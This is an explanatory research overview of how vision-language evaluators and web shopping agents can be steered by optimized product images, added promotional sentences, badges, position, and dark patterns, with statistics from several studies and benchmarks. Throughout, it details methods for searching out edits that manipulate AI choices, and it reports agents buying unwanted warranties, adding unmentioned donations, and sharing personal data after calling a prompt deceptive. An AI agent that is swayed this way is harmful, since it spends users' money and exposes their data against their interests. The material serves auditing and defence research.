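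The place where a picture appears can also affect the result. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven vision-language models on questions with several possible answers. Reversing the order of the options changed between 3.5% and 36% of the answers on most of the datasets, and between 30% and 45% on the remaining one. To include position in the utility model, one can add a bonus β for the picture that comes first:

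P(a over b when a comes first) = σ(U(a) − U(b) + β)

If two pictures are equally good and β is 1.10, the one shown first wins 75% of the time. A search that always showed its new edit first would score a worthless edit as highly as a good one. If the evaluator sees the pair in both orders, the worthless edit wins 75% of the time when shown first and 25% when shown second, which averages to 50%. Cherep and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same picture won both times.

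Each item also needs its own baseline. In Seip and Hein's shop, agents chose unaltered products about 20% of the time on average, as they would if they picked one of the five at random. But they consistently favoured some products and avoided others. A researcher who assumed a 20% baseline for a popular product would credit the edit with clicks the product was already getting.

### The evaluator and the stopping rule

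All the searches in *Visual Persuasion* used Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator. Using one model makes the searches comparable, but they can miss features that affect only other models. The evaluator also just names one of two pictures, whereas a full web agent scrolls through a page with prices and reviews and then clicks on something. This difference matters because the format of a reply can change which cues a model follows.

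Cherep and colleagues ran each search for at least 10 rounds and at most 30. Within those limits, a search can stop when several proposals in a row are rejected (a "patience" rule) or when two competing versions win about equally often. Either rule saves money once progress slows. But stopping this way shows only that the proposer's recent ideas no longer help. The evaluator may have other preferences that a different proposer would find.

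### VisualTextGrad and VisualFeedbackDescent

Cherep and colleagues compared three search methods. Each builds on the same instruction, which tells the editor to make the item more appealing while keeping the item itself exactly unchanged. They call the result of applying this instruction once, with no search, the zero-shot edit.

VisualTextGrad adapts *TextGrad* (2024), a method that improves text by using written criticism in place of a numerical gradient. In each iteration:

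1. The editor applies the current instruction to the picture.
2. A language model criticizes the instruction and suggests how to make the item more appealing.
3. A second step combines the recent criticisms and rewrites the instruction, within the rule against changing the item.

The published algorithm gives the critic the text of the instruction and the item's category but never compares the new picture with the old one, so a harmful revision can survive. Because no choice between pictures guides the search, its sequence of edits also gives little evidence of what the evaluator relies on, and researchers have to measure that afterwards.

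VisualFeedbackDescent does compare pictures. It adapts the method of Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, which keeps the best version so far and replaces it only when a new version wins. The visual form works as follows:

1. A proposer writes a new instruction, using the best one so far and the evaluator's comments on earlier attempts.
2. The editor produces the new picture.
3. The evaluator compares it with the current best picture in both orders. If the two answers disagree, it tries again, up to three times in all.
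4. If the new picture wins, it becomes the best so far and the search clears the old comments. Otherwise the search keeps the comments for the next proposal.
5. The search stops after a set number of failures in a row.

The comments matter because a win or a loss gives very little information. Lee and colleagues argue that a search guided only by wins and losses slows down exponentially as the number of things it could change grows, while useful comments can avoid this by suggesting a direction. Their proof relies on idealized assumptions, but the idea is intuitive, since learning that a chair lost doesn't tell the proposer what to do next. In one example from *Visual Persuasion*, the evaluator suggested more texture contrast on the walls or floor, which the proposer can act on immediately.

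However, these comments are a form of visible reasoning and may not give the real reason for the choice. A false reason does limited damage, since the resulting edit still has to win a comparison. The greater risk is that the proposer never tries features that the evaluator doesn't mention. Searches guided by comments are therefore poorly suited to finding unverbalized biases, such as the effect of religion on the simulated loan officers, unless the proposer also tries changes that the comments don't suggest.

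### One round of CVPO

The third method, competitive visual prompt optimization (CVPO), was new in *Visual Persuasion*. It keeps two versions of a picture in competition and repeatedly replaces the loser. Suppose that version A shows a chair on a terrace and version B shows it in a library. One round might go like this:

1. Three judges compare A and B, each in both orders, which takes six evaluator calls. The judges are all Gemini 3 Flash, with three differently worded roles.
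2. Two judges pick the terrace both times. The third picks whichever picture comes first, so its answers cancel out, and the terrace wins.
3. The judges' replies also describe the losing picture's strengths and weaknesses and what would have made them choose it. One might say that the library is too dark.
4. The proposer uses these comments and the history of the search to write three new instructions, and the editor produces three challengers.
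5. A local contest among the challengers decides which one replaces the library. The winner meets the terrace in the next round.

Cherep and colleagues don't specify how many calls the local contest takes. If all three judges compared every pair of challengers in both orders, the contest would add 18 calls, for a total of 24 in the round. The search ends when the two sides get close to the same number of votes.

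CVPO needed the fewest rounds, but it produces three challengers in each. Its 17.4 rounds therefore come to about 52 pictures, roughly twice as many as VisualFeedbackDescent produces. To test whether the extra pictures explained its success, Cherep and colleagues also ran CVPO with one challenger per round. It took 17.9 rounds on average and still beat VisualFeedbackDescent, but by a smaller margin, so the extra challengers account for only part of its advantage.

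| Method | Average iterations | Evaluator calls to compare two versions | Gain over the zero-shot edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30 | None during the search | Sometimes small or negligible |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 24.9 | 2 to 6 | Often 0.1 to 0.3 |
| CVPO | 17.4 | 6, plus the local contest | Often 0.1 to 0.3 |

### Gains and costs

The zero-shot edit raised the probability that a model would choose an image by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, averaged over nine models. Further search with CVPO or VisualFeedbackDescent often added another 0.1 to 0.3. When Cherep and colleagues compared the methods' final images against each other, CVPO won most often on average, VisualFeedbackDescent won nearly as often, and VisualTextGrad won far less often.

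These gains are easy to misread, because each version's score averages its results against the other two versions. Take the earlier example, in which each version beats the previous one 75% of the time and the final version beats the original 90% of the time. The scores would be:

- **Original:** (0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.175
- **Zero-shot edit:** (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5
- **Final version:** (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825

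Each step adds 0.325 to the score, although the newer version's win rate is only 0.25 above an even split. The three scores in such a comparison always add up to 1.5, so improving the final version also lowers the other two scores.

The project, including the tests after the searches, took more than 1.8 million requests to AI models, 2.75 billion tokens and 125,000 generated images. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model is sensitive to presentation could get a clear answer from the zero-shot edits, using a small fraction of these resources. Search is more useful for finding stronger edits and recording which changes succeeded along the way. The zero-shot edit is the fair baseline for search, because the editor's first attempt already accounts for much of the improvement over the original.

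### How a run goes wrong

A search can raise an item's score by improving the item itself. In their summaries of the VisualFeedbackDescent edits to products, Cherep and colleagues list changed materials, added logos and added promotional text, despite the instruction to leave the product alone. An edit has this problem if it introduces a difference that would belong in the item's written description, such as leather in place of canvas. Matching tests may miss such differences, so someone has to compare the pictures detail by detail. Added text needs particular care, because the evaluator may be responding to a claim or request in the text.

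A model shows position bias when reordering the images changes its pick. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked a small vision-language model to pick the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts. It chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% for random choice, and changing the order changed its pick on 60% of the prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it picked whichever image came first, so the average human rating of its pick was 0, 0.5 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on the order.

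Adding another judge doesn't necessarily help. Seo's small model and a second, weaker one agreed on 59 prompts, and on those the small model's picks had lower human ratings than random picks. Both models favoured early positions, so they could agree without responding to the images' content. CVPO's three judges are a single model with different instructions and could also share a bias, so the swapped orders are essential.

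Requiring the same answer in every order worked well for Seo's small model. The picks that passed had much better human ratings than random picks, while the rest were slightly worse than random. But a larger model had almost no position bias, and there the rule mostly threw away good decisions. A strict rule can hide weak but real preferences, so researchers also need to look at the comparisons it rejects.

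Random variation in the evaluator's answers can also look like improvement. If an edit has no effect and the evaluator answers at random, the new picture wins in both orders a quarter of the time, the old one wins in both a quarter of the time, and the answers disagree the other half. When they disagree, VisualFeedbackDescent repeats the comparison, up to three attempts in all, so the chance of accepting the useless edit is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 44%. The retries therefore undo most of the protection from comparing the pictures in both orders.

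A fresh set of calls can identify such an edit, because it will win only about half of its comparisons. Accepting it may not make the final picture any worse, but it adds a meaningless change to the list of edits that worked. Repeating the comparison before accepting an edit would prevent most of these errors, but this requires more calls.

A random baseline is another safeguard. The search in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* was 3.5 to 6.9 times as effective as adding icons at random, even on the models that were hardest to mislead. After a first success, its icons kept working in more than 15% of cases on one measure, compared with under 1% for random icons. This is good evidence that the search found something repeatable and didn't just get lucky once.

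Finally, a search can fit its edits too closely to one evaluator or one set of competing items. The sign is a win rate that drops sharply when either changes. To guard against fitting to particular competitors, Seip and Hein varied the other products during the search and used a separate set of products to choose the final photograph. They then measured the photograph's success in each of the five positions, against products they had not used in either step.

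Their results still depended on the model. The photographs worked almost as well on three of four models that other developers had adapted from the originals. On the fourth, the success rate fell by 37 to 46 percentage points, and on two commercial models it stayed close to the baseline. Cherep and colleagues tested their finished pictures on eight models besides Gemini 3 Flash. If the pictures worked much less well on those eight, that would suggest the search had exploited quirks of its evaluator.

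## Naming the features and confirming them one at a time

When a search ends, researchers have pictures that the evaluator prefers, but they don't know which changes caused the preference. They therefore look for changes that recur across many of the pictures, name them, and test whether each one affects the choice by itself.

### From pictures to themes

Cherep and colleagues automated the naming. They had run three search methods on 100 images for each of four decisions, which gave them 1,200 before-and-after pairs. They processed each set of 100 pairs separately:

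1. A vision-language model compares the original picture with the final one and describes what changed.
2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the most similar descriptions, then groups the groups. The 100 descriptions form 50 clusters, then 25, then 13, and so on up to a single cluster.
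4. A language model summarizes each small cluster as a few themes. For larger clusters, it summarizes the earlier summaries instead of the original descriptions.

| Decision | Examples of themes |
|---|---|
| Hotels | Indoor plants, luxury furniture, warm lighting, added guests and staff |
| Houses | Dusk skies with lit windows, fuller gardens, no power lines or parked cars |
| Job candidates | Business suits, office backgrounds, closer framing, smiles |
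| Products | Furnished or outdoor settings, props, golden light, people using the product |

These themes are easy to read, but they lose detail as the summaries get more general. An olive tree beside a chair might become "plants" at one level and "props" at the next. The top-level themes also have no counts, so "plants" could describe 90 of the hotel pictures or 20. But each summary links back to the descriptions below it, so someone could go through the pairs and count.

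### Proposer bias

A change can recur among accepted suggestions because the evaluator favors it or because the proposer keeps suggesting it. Suppose a proposer includes warm lighting in 80 of its 100 suggestions, and the evaluator accepts a quarter of all suggestions regardless of lighting. Of the 25 accepted suggestions, 20 will have warm lighting. Warm lighting would look like the strongest theme in the set, although it had no effect on the evaluator's choices.

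The control is to compare acceptance rates. In this example, the evaluator accepts 20 of the 80 warm suggestions and 5 of the 20 others, or 25% of each. If it still accepted 20 of the warm suggestions but only 1 of the others, warm lighting would be a good candidate for a real preference. The themes in *Visual Persuasion* describe only the original and final pictures, so they can't distinguish these cases. The rejected suggestions are a natural comparison group, and both search methods that compare pictures produce many of them.

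The proposer's instructions and habits may explain some of the themes. The instructions listed which aspects of a picture it could change, such as clothing and accessories for job candidates or landscaping and lighting for houses, so it is unsurprising that the themes concern clothes and gardens. The instructions didn't ask for suits or dusk skies, so those details are more informative, though they may still reflect what the proposer has learned about job photographs and property listings.

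The summarizer's instructions also contained hints. They gave formal attire as an example of a well-named theme and mentioned golden-hour lighting in a sample answer, and both appeared in the results. The summarizer probably didn't invent the formal attire, but these examples may have led it to sort changes into those categories and overlook others.

The three search methods arrived at similar themes, which Cherep and colleagues take as a sign that the themes reflect stable properties of the evaluator. But the methods also shared an image editor and similar instructions, which could explain the overlap on their own. VisualTextGrad produced plants, dusk skies and business suits even though the evaluator never chooses between pictures during its search.

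The theme names also don't explain why some pictures win. When the final pictures from all three methods competed, nine models chose VisualTextGrad's only 13% to 31% of the time, so the other pictures' advantage came mostly from something other than the shared themes. The differences between methods may be more useful. For hotels, VisualTextGrad moved towards beige and grey, while CVPO moved towards ochre, emerald and navy. That suggests testing strong colour, which a researcher who looked only for shared themes would have missed.

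### Distillation as a test of adding

To check that the themes affect choices, Cherep and colleagues gave the image editor the themes from CVPO for each decision and had it apply them as guidelines in a single edit, without a search. They call this distillation, and it corresponds to the adding test from the work on image classifiers.

For hotels and houses, the distilled pictures came closer to the success of the fully optimized pictures than the zero-shot edits did. For job candidates they did slightly better than the optimized pictures, but for products they did worse than the zero-shot edits. On 20 new images per decision, the distilled pictures again beat the zero-shot edits for three of the four decisions, which is good evidence that the themes aren't tied to the particular pictures used in the search.

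A plausible explanation for the failure with products is that the guidelines covered 20 categories at once, so they included details irrelevant to a product such as a bed, like copper cookware and open products showing cash and credit cards. Cherep and colleagues therefore extracted themes for each category separately and repeated the test. The average choice probability was 59.2% for distilled pictures, 55.9% for zero-shot edits and 35.9% for originals. They say this strongly supports their explanation. Distilled pictures did overtake zero-shot edits, but by only 3.3 points, with a p-value of about 0.1, so the themes may have added nothing.

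Even where distillation worked, the comparison has a weakness. The distilled instruction contained the themes, but it also gave the editor an expert role and told it to make substantial changes. The zero-shot instruction did neither. The hotel pictures might have improved partly because the editor changed more. The product results are some evidence against this, since the same instruction to make substantial changes didn't help there. A better control would keep the role and that instruction but replace the themes with ones from rejected edits. If the pictures still improved by the same amount, the themes would not explain the improvement.

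Distillation also combines five or six themes at once. It can show that suits, offices, smiles, closer framing and desk objects together influence the evaluator, but not whether smiles contribute to that effect.

### Normalization as a test of removing

Cherep and colleagues also tried to remove the effect, using what they call image normalization. Before the evaluator saw a pair of pictures, another model looked for differences such as lighting, background and props, and wrote instructions for evening them out. Three passes of this brought the choice rates closer together than one pass or none, but the evaluators still favoured the optimized pictures. Their choices also depended more often on the order of the pictures.

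This is only loosely a test of removing a feature, because normalization changes both pictures. Cherep and colleagues found that it gave the originals some of the optimized pictures' properties. Suppose the optimized picture's hidden utility from the search starts 1.2 above the original's, so it wins 77% of the time. If normalization lowers its utility by 0.4 and raises the original's by 0.4, the gap falls to 0.4 and the win rate to 60%, with half of the narrowing due to the original becoming more attractive.

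The advantage that remains is also hard to interpret. The normalizing model may have removed the right features only partly, or missed a feature that nobody had named. And since it is meant to remove every difference, even complete success wouldn't show which one mattered. A more direct test would take the house at dusk, restore the daylight and leave the garden unchanged. A control edit of similar size should keep the dusk.

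### Restyling one thing at a time

Yu and colleagues' study of web pages, which they call VAF (for "visual attribute factors"), avoids several of these problems because its 48 restylings changed only an item's styling code. A line of code that sets a background colour changes nothing else, whereas an image editor asked for a sunset may also move a tree. They tested each restyling on four agents, with 50 runs per page.

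Background colour raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average across seven colours. Cards at 1.2 and 1.5 times normal size had click rates about 12 and 20 points higher than a card shrunk to 0.8 times. Position had a larger effect. Moving the item from first to last cut the click rate of OpenAI's agent from 36% to under 1%, and that of GLM-4.1V from 28% to 3%. Blurring the whole card by one pixel cut the rate for OpenAI's agent from 36% to 6%. Blurring only the photograph usually had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the agents depend on the card's text.

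Yu and colleagues conclude that fonts have only a minor influence. That is fair on average, but fonts had large effects on individual agents. Setting the text in Merriweather, a serif font, raised GLM-4.1V's clicks from 28% to 64%, almost as much as the orange background did. Arial doubled GLM-4.1V's clicks to 56% and cut those of Qwen3-VL, another openly available model, from 32% to 10%. There are similar exceptions for the photograph, as slightly blurring it cut Qwen3-VL's clicks to 6%. Fonts are therefore worth testing when auditing one of these agents, even though their average effect across the four is small.

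### How much is noise

Because agents choose somewhat at random, a click rate from a limited number of runs is only an estimate. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true click rate and n is the number of runs. At a click rate of 25%, 50 runs give a standard error of 6.1 points, so the estimate will usually fall within about 12 points of the truth. With 250 runs, which is 50 on each of the five pages, the margin shrinks to 5.4 points.

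A test compares two such noisy estimates, one for the original page and one for the variant. If both rates are near 25%, the margin for the difference is √2 times as large as for a single rate, or about 17 points with 50 runs each and 7.6 points with 250. A 10-point effect could easily go unnoticed on one page but still show up in the average across all five. More runs on the same five pages would reduce this error, but they wouldn't show whether a sixth page behaves the same way.

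Testing many variants also produces chance findings. If none of the 48 had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 91%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 48, or about 0.001. Here is how some of the overall p-values from Yu and colleagues compare with it:

| Change to the item | p-value | Below 0.05 | Below 0.001 |
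|---|---|---|---|
| Whole card slightly blurred | 0.00015 | Yes | Yes |
| Moved to last place | 0.0003 | Yes | Yes |
| Orange background | 0.0008 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyan background | 0.0013 | Yes | No |
| Purple text | 0.0014 | Yes | No |
| Largest text size | 0.023 | Yes | No |
| Merriweather font | 0.033 | Yes | No |
| Card enlarged 1.5 times | 0.080 | No | No |

Only the first three of the variants tested pass the stricter threshold. The correction is harsh, and a method that allows a small share of false discoveries would also keep cyan, purple text and a slightly stronger blur. The table doesn't match the paper's summary very well. Yu and colleagues list item size among the strong influences and fonts among the weak ones, but the enlarged card misses even the ordinary threshold, while several fonts pass it.

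Part of the reason is the choice of a Wilcoxon test, which gives more weight to changes that go in the same direction in most comparisons than to changes that are very large in a few. Enlarging the card raised Qwen3-VL's clicks from 32% to 68%, far more than noise could explain. But UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, clicked slightly more often on a shrunken card than on the original. Card size clearly affects Qwen3-VL, but the evidence that it affects agents in general is weak.

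The largest of 48 measured effects is also likely to be an overestimate, because a variant is more likely to rank first if luck helped it. The same applies to the winners of an automated search, which may have tried dozens of edits. In both cases, researchers should estimate the effect size from new runs made after choosing what to test.

### Price, ratings, order and wording

Before *Visual Persuasion*, some of the same researchers ran controlled tests of text in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They asked 17 models to visit two product pages and put the better product in the cart. The agents read the pages' code and saw no pictures. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and added a short sentence under the title of one product, the other or neither.

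They then removed the competing reasons for a choice. In the original pairs, both ratings and prices could differ. In the second stage, they picked new pairs with equal ratings. In the third, they kept those pairs and rewrote the displayed prices to be equal too. The table shows how much being the cheaper product changed the chance of being chosen, in percentage points. In the last column, "cheaper" means cheaper before the rewrite.

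| Model | Ratings and prices differ | Only prices differ | Neither differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | −9.0 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | −11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | −4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −10.2 |

None of the values in the last column is statistically significant, so in this removal test the agents' preference for the cheaper product disappeared once the prices were equal. The models must have been responding to the displayed price, because any other differences between the products, such as a simpler title or a more familiar brand, were still there.

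The rise between the first two columns is harder to interpret because the product pairs changed too. Cherep, Ma and colleagues think that many agents go by ratings first and turn to price when ratings are equal. When ratings differed, the higher rating typically added 30 to 80 points to a product's chances of being chosen. If they are right, a feature that seems unimportant in one test could decide the choice in another. In an extreme case, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it had viewed first so consistently, with an effect of about 90 points, that price and ratings had almost no influence.

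The added sentences followed the same pattern. For GPT-5, they added 21.7 points when only prices differed and 53.3 points when prices were also equal. The effect depended on the wording. Averaged over the models, the most effective sentence said that Wirecutter, a product review site, had made the item its top pick. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, and a claim that the item was a best seller came third.

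The user's instructions can change these effects. When Cherep, Ma and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added sentences nearly vanished. When they said the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed the sentences almost every time and mostly ignored price and ratings. A measurement of how much an agent relies on a cue therefore describes an agent given a particular instruction, and a bare request for "the best product" leaves the agent unusually free to use whatever cues it finds.

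Changing one feature at a time is not the only way to separate features. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, varied several together in a mock shop, but at random, so that no feature consistently appeared alongside another. They then fitted a model in which each product has the utility

U = position effect + badge effects + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ rating + b₃ ln(reviews) + product effect

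and the probability of choosing a product is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all the products on the page. With two products, this gives the same formula as the hidden utility in the search. The product effect absorbs anything fixed about an item, such as its brand.

For a product that an agent would normally choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised the rate to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Raising the product's rating by 0.1 had the largest effect on GPT-4.1, which then chose it 20.3% of the time. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report effects in the same directions and include newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

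Position also mattered, but no single place was best for every model. Moving one product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 choose it about five times as often, while moving it to the top left corner gave only half that increase. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much. The effects of position and badges persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, so they can't be purely visual. Some of the position effect may arise before the agent compares products. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that agents in 7,000 shopping sessions were least likely to inspect the listings in the middle.

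A fitted model like this can also express a cue's effect as an equivalent price increase. For Claude Sonnet 4, b₁ is −1.623 and a badge adds 1.060 to the utility, so the badge offsets a price increase of about 92%, because e^(1.060 / 1.623) ≈ 1.92. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge offsets an increase of 138%.

Using these units can change how models compare. An extra 0.1 in rating adds slightly more utility for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for Claude Sonnet 4, but it offsets a smaller price rise (28% versus 35%) because Gemini reacts more strongly to price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which builds an auditing method on this idea, also warns that such figures depend on price sensitivity and shouldn't be read as the strength of the cue.

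The large figures also rely on the assumption that utility falls steadily with the logarithm of price. Cherep, Ma and colleagues found something closer to a threshold, where being clearly cheaper mattered but being even cheaper added little. If an agent behaves like that, a seller can't trust the formula's estimate of the effect of nearly doubling a price.

### From a winning edit to a claim about the agent

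The controlled tests suggest how to check the winners of a search. The most common obstacle is that a winner combines several changes. In the earlier example, the picture of the chair gained a clifftop terrace, golden-hour light, an infinity pool and olive trees. These four changes can appear in 16 combinations, but eight new pictures are enough to give a good idea of what each change does. Four of them add one change to the original, and the other four remove one change from the finished picture.

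Both halves of the test are necessary because the effect of one change can depend on another. Suppose adding golden-hour light to the plain picture raises its utility by only 0.2, but removing the light from the finished picture lowers its utility by 0.9. The light then works mainly in combination with something else, perhaps the pool that reflects it. A researcher who tested it only on the plain picture would have dismissed it. With more than four or five changes, it is more efficient to include each at random and fit a model, as Allouah and colleagues did.

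A single change can still be a real improvement. For example, the editor added pools to some houses, and an open wallet lets a buyer see how many cards it holds. The text tests have the same problem, because "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item for anyone who wants two.

One control is to state the facts in both listings. If the evaluator knows that neither house has a pool and still prefers the picture with one, the pool's value can't justify the preference. Another is to compare edits that add the same thing, such as the same pool at noon and at dusk. A third is to measure how large a price difference an edit can offset. If it is far more than the improvement could be worth, most of the edit's effect must come from something else.

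None of these checks can recover a feature that the search never tried. For example, a search that edits only photographs cannot show that ratings affect an agent's choices. A search for more attractive pictures also discards changes that repel the evaluator. Yet two of the three effects that passed the strict threshold in the study by Yu and colleagues, the blurred card and the last place on the page, drove agents away. Running the search in reverse, to make an item less popular, would help find such features, as would using a proposer with different instructions or testing a fixed list of changes alongside the search.

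A failed attempt is weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features, and ran 200 trials before and after. In 75% of the combinations of product category and agent, the single rewrite made no significant difference. In the others the gains were large, up to 23.6 points for an iPhone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. Someone who tried only one of the unsuccessful categories might have concluded that description wording has no effect on these agents.

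## Telling what the agent noticed from what it missed

Tests can confirm that a change to a page affects an agent without showing whether the agent noticed the change. Suppose a banner in an online shop warns that an air fryer is about to sell out, and the agent buys it because of the banner. The agent must have noticed the banner and given it some weight. Now suppose the checkout page has a pre-ticked box for a warranty, and the agent pays for the warranty. That trick works best if the agent never notices the box. A search would count both as successes, but only the first would point to something the agent attends to.

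*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) uses a warranty like this to show why such failures are hard to spot in a log of the agent's actions. Every click looks correct because checking out is the right step for the user's task, but the harm comes from what was already in the cart.

A success rate combines the runs in which the agent noticed the element with those in which it didn't. If n is the share of runs in which it noticed, then

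success rate = n × P(success if noticed) + (1 − n) × P(success if missed)

Suppose the agent notices the banner in 80% of runs and then buys the advertised air fryer 70% of the time. In the other runs, it picks one of two air fryers at random. The banner's success rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. On the checkout page, the agent notices the ticked warranty box in 40% of runs and leaves it ticked in 15% of those. In the other 60%, the box always stays ticked, so the warranty's success rate is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 1, which is also 66%. If both elements become impossible to overlook, the banner's rate rises to 70% and the warranty's falls to 15%. Making an element more conspicuous can therefore help show whether it works because the agent notices it or because the agent misses it, without relying on the agent's self-reports.

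### Six types of dark pattern

DECEPTICON, a test set from Cuvin and colleagues, has 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. On the control versions of the generated pages, the six main agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks and never produced the unwanted outcome, so the dark patterns must have caused nearly all the failures on the versions that included them.

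The generated pages came from a loop much like an automated search. A language model wrote a dark pattern into a site, and a test agent tried the task. Cuvin and colleagues could have used the agent's results to make the pattern harder to avoid in further rounds, but they ran only one round so that the patterns wouldn't be fitted to that agent. People then checked 1,990 candidates and kept 600. The results therefore show how agents respond to fairly ordinary tricks, whereas a long search might find tricks that work on only one model.

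The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the pattern achieved its aim on the generated sites.

| Type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | Range across six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 95.9 | 91.7 | 85.7 | 85.7–100 |
| Social proof | 88.6 | 94.1 | 60.0 | 60.0–94.1 |
| Urgency | 76.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0–87.5 |
| Forced action | 65.0 | 45.5 | 66.7 | 45.5–72.2 |
| Sneaking | 62.5 | 86.2 | 50.0 | 50.0–86.2 |
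| Misdirection | 50.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 47.4–65.6 |
| All types | 70.8 | 68.3 | 59.6 | 59.6–78.5 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell for manipulative interfaces at similar overall rates, but GPT-5 fell for urgency more often than sneaking, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell for sneaking far more often than urgency. The two ran in different agent software, which may explain some of the difference. Still, someone who saw only the overall rates would think the agents had much the same weakness.

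Even the results for a single type can mix different causes. Obstruction includes pages with pop-ups, which an agent has to deal with, and pages that hide prices, where it may never see the price. The 95.9% for GPT-5 doesn't show how much each kind of page contributed.

Cuvin and colleagues also read the agents' visible reasoning and found three common failures. Some agents ignored the pattern, for example by checking out with a donation they had not added and never mentioned. Others trusted it, like the agent that chose between two air fryers, both priced at $882.90, and preferred the one "reduced" from $1,669.99. In the third failure, the agent spotted the trick but still reasoned its way to the wrong answer. Faced with a double-negative question, one agent called it deceptive, said it didn't want to share personal information, and then picked the option that shared it.

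Models can often identify dark patterns when asked. Cuvin and colleagues showed four models the same screenshots and page text that the agents received and asked whether a dark pattern was present. GPT-5 correctly identified one at some point in 69% of tasks, yet as an agent it fell for the patterns in 71% of attempts. If both tests used the same mix of tasks, patterns it couldn't identify account for at most 31 of those 71 percentage points, and at least 40 come from patterns it could identify when asked. But the question told the model what to look for, so it may not have noticed those patterns while doing an ordinary task such as buying an air fryer.

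### Larger models and longer reasoning

Dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer. Their success rate on the openly available Qwen2.5-VL models rose from 43.8% at 3 billion parameters to 73.7% at 72 billion. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 38.5% with a budget of 256 reasoning tokens to 57.7% with 2,048 and 71.2% with 16,384. On o3, however, it stayed between 67% and 70% at every level of reasoning effort.

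Part of the rise probably comes from weak agents that didn't get far enough to fall for anything. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and at least 44.5% of its attempts ended with neither the task done nor the pattern triggered. For the 32-billion-parameter model that minimum was 4.2%, and the patterns succeeded about as often against it as against the largest model. Gemini's first increase is hard to interpret for the same reason. But with 2,048 tokens Gemini already got far enough in most attempts, and the larger budget still made it more susceptible while cutting its task success from 38.5% to 26.9%.

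One example shows how more reasoning can do harm. The task was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. Gemini noticed the pop-up in both runs. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different model. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile and bought Air Fryer B.

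These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones show the opposite trend. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces, each with exactly one product that best meets the user's stated criteria. They compared a neutral version of each with one that steers buyers through sponsored slots, late disclosure of costs and six other commercial methods. In the steered version of the general store, at low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never bought the best product, GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. High reasoning effort raised Sol's rate to 90.0%, but GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%.

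The two tests differ in ways that may matter as much as the models' age. CAVEAT gives agents criteria they can check, so longer reasoning can help, whereas an agent asked for the best of two apparently equal air fryers has little to reason about except the advertising. CAVEAT also contains no false claims. This may help explain why scarcity and social proof together lowered Sol's rate by only 1.7 points when Li and colleagues tested them without the other methods, even though social proof was among the most effective types in DECEPTICON. Such cues may mainly influence agents when the options otherwise seem equal.

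Sponsored placement had the largest effect on Sol, at 36.7 points. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent visited the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, it visited the product in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The 15 extra visits can explain at most 15 of those purchases, so the slot must also have changed what the agent did after visiting the product.

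The agent may have found an acceptable product early and stopped looking before it saw the better ones, rather than taken the sponsored label as a sign of quality. In a larger version of the shop, with 88 pages of results, Sol at high reasoning effort stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and never bought the best product. Researchers therefore have to check whether the agent saw the alternatives as well as the manipulation.

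### Failures that look like resistance

An agent can also avoid a dark pattern by failing at its task. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on TrickyArena, a set of four websites with 14 patterns that researchers can switch on and off. With one pattern present, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The rate was 72% for Skyvern and 12% for Agent-E.

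Agent-E was not especially careful. In 66% of its runs, it neither completed the task nor triggered the pattern. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such runs by the three weakest agents, and in most of them the agent got stuck in a loop or failed before the pattern could take effect. For example, an agent that never reaches the checkout can't be misled by a warranty in the cart. *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small model fell for deceptive elements in 2% of tasks but completed only 6.5%.

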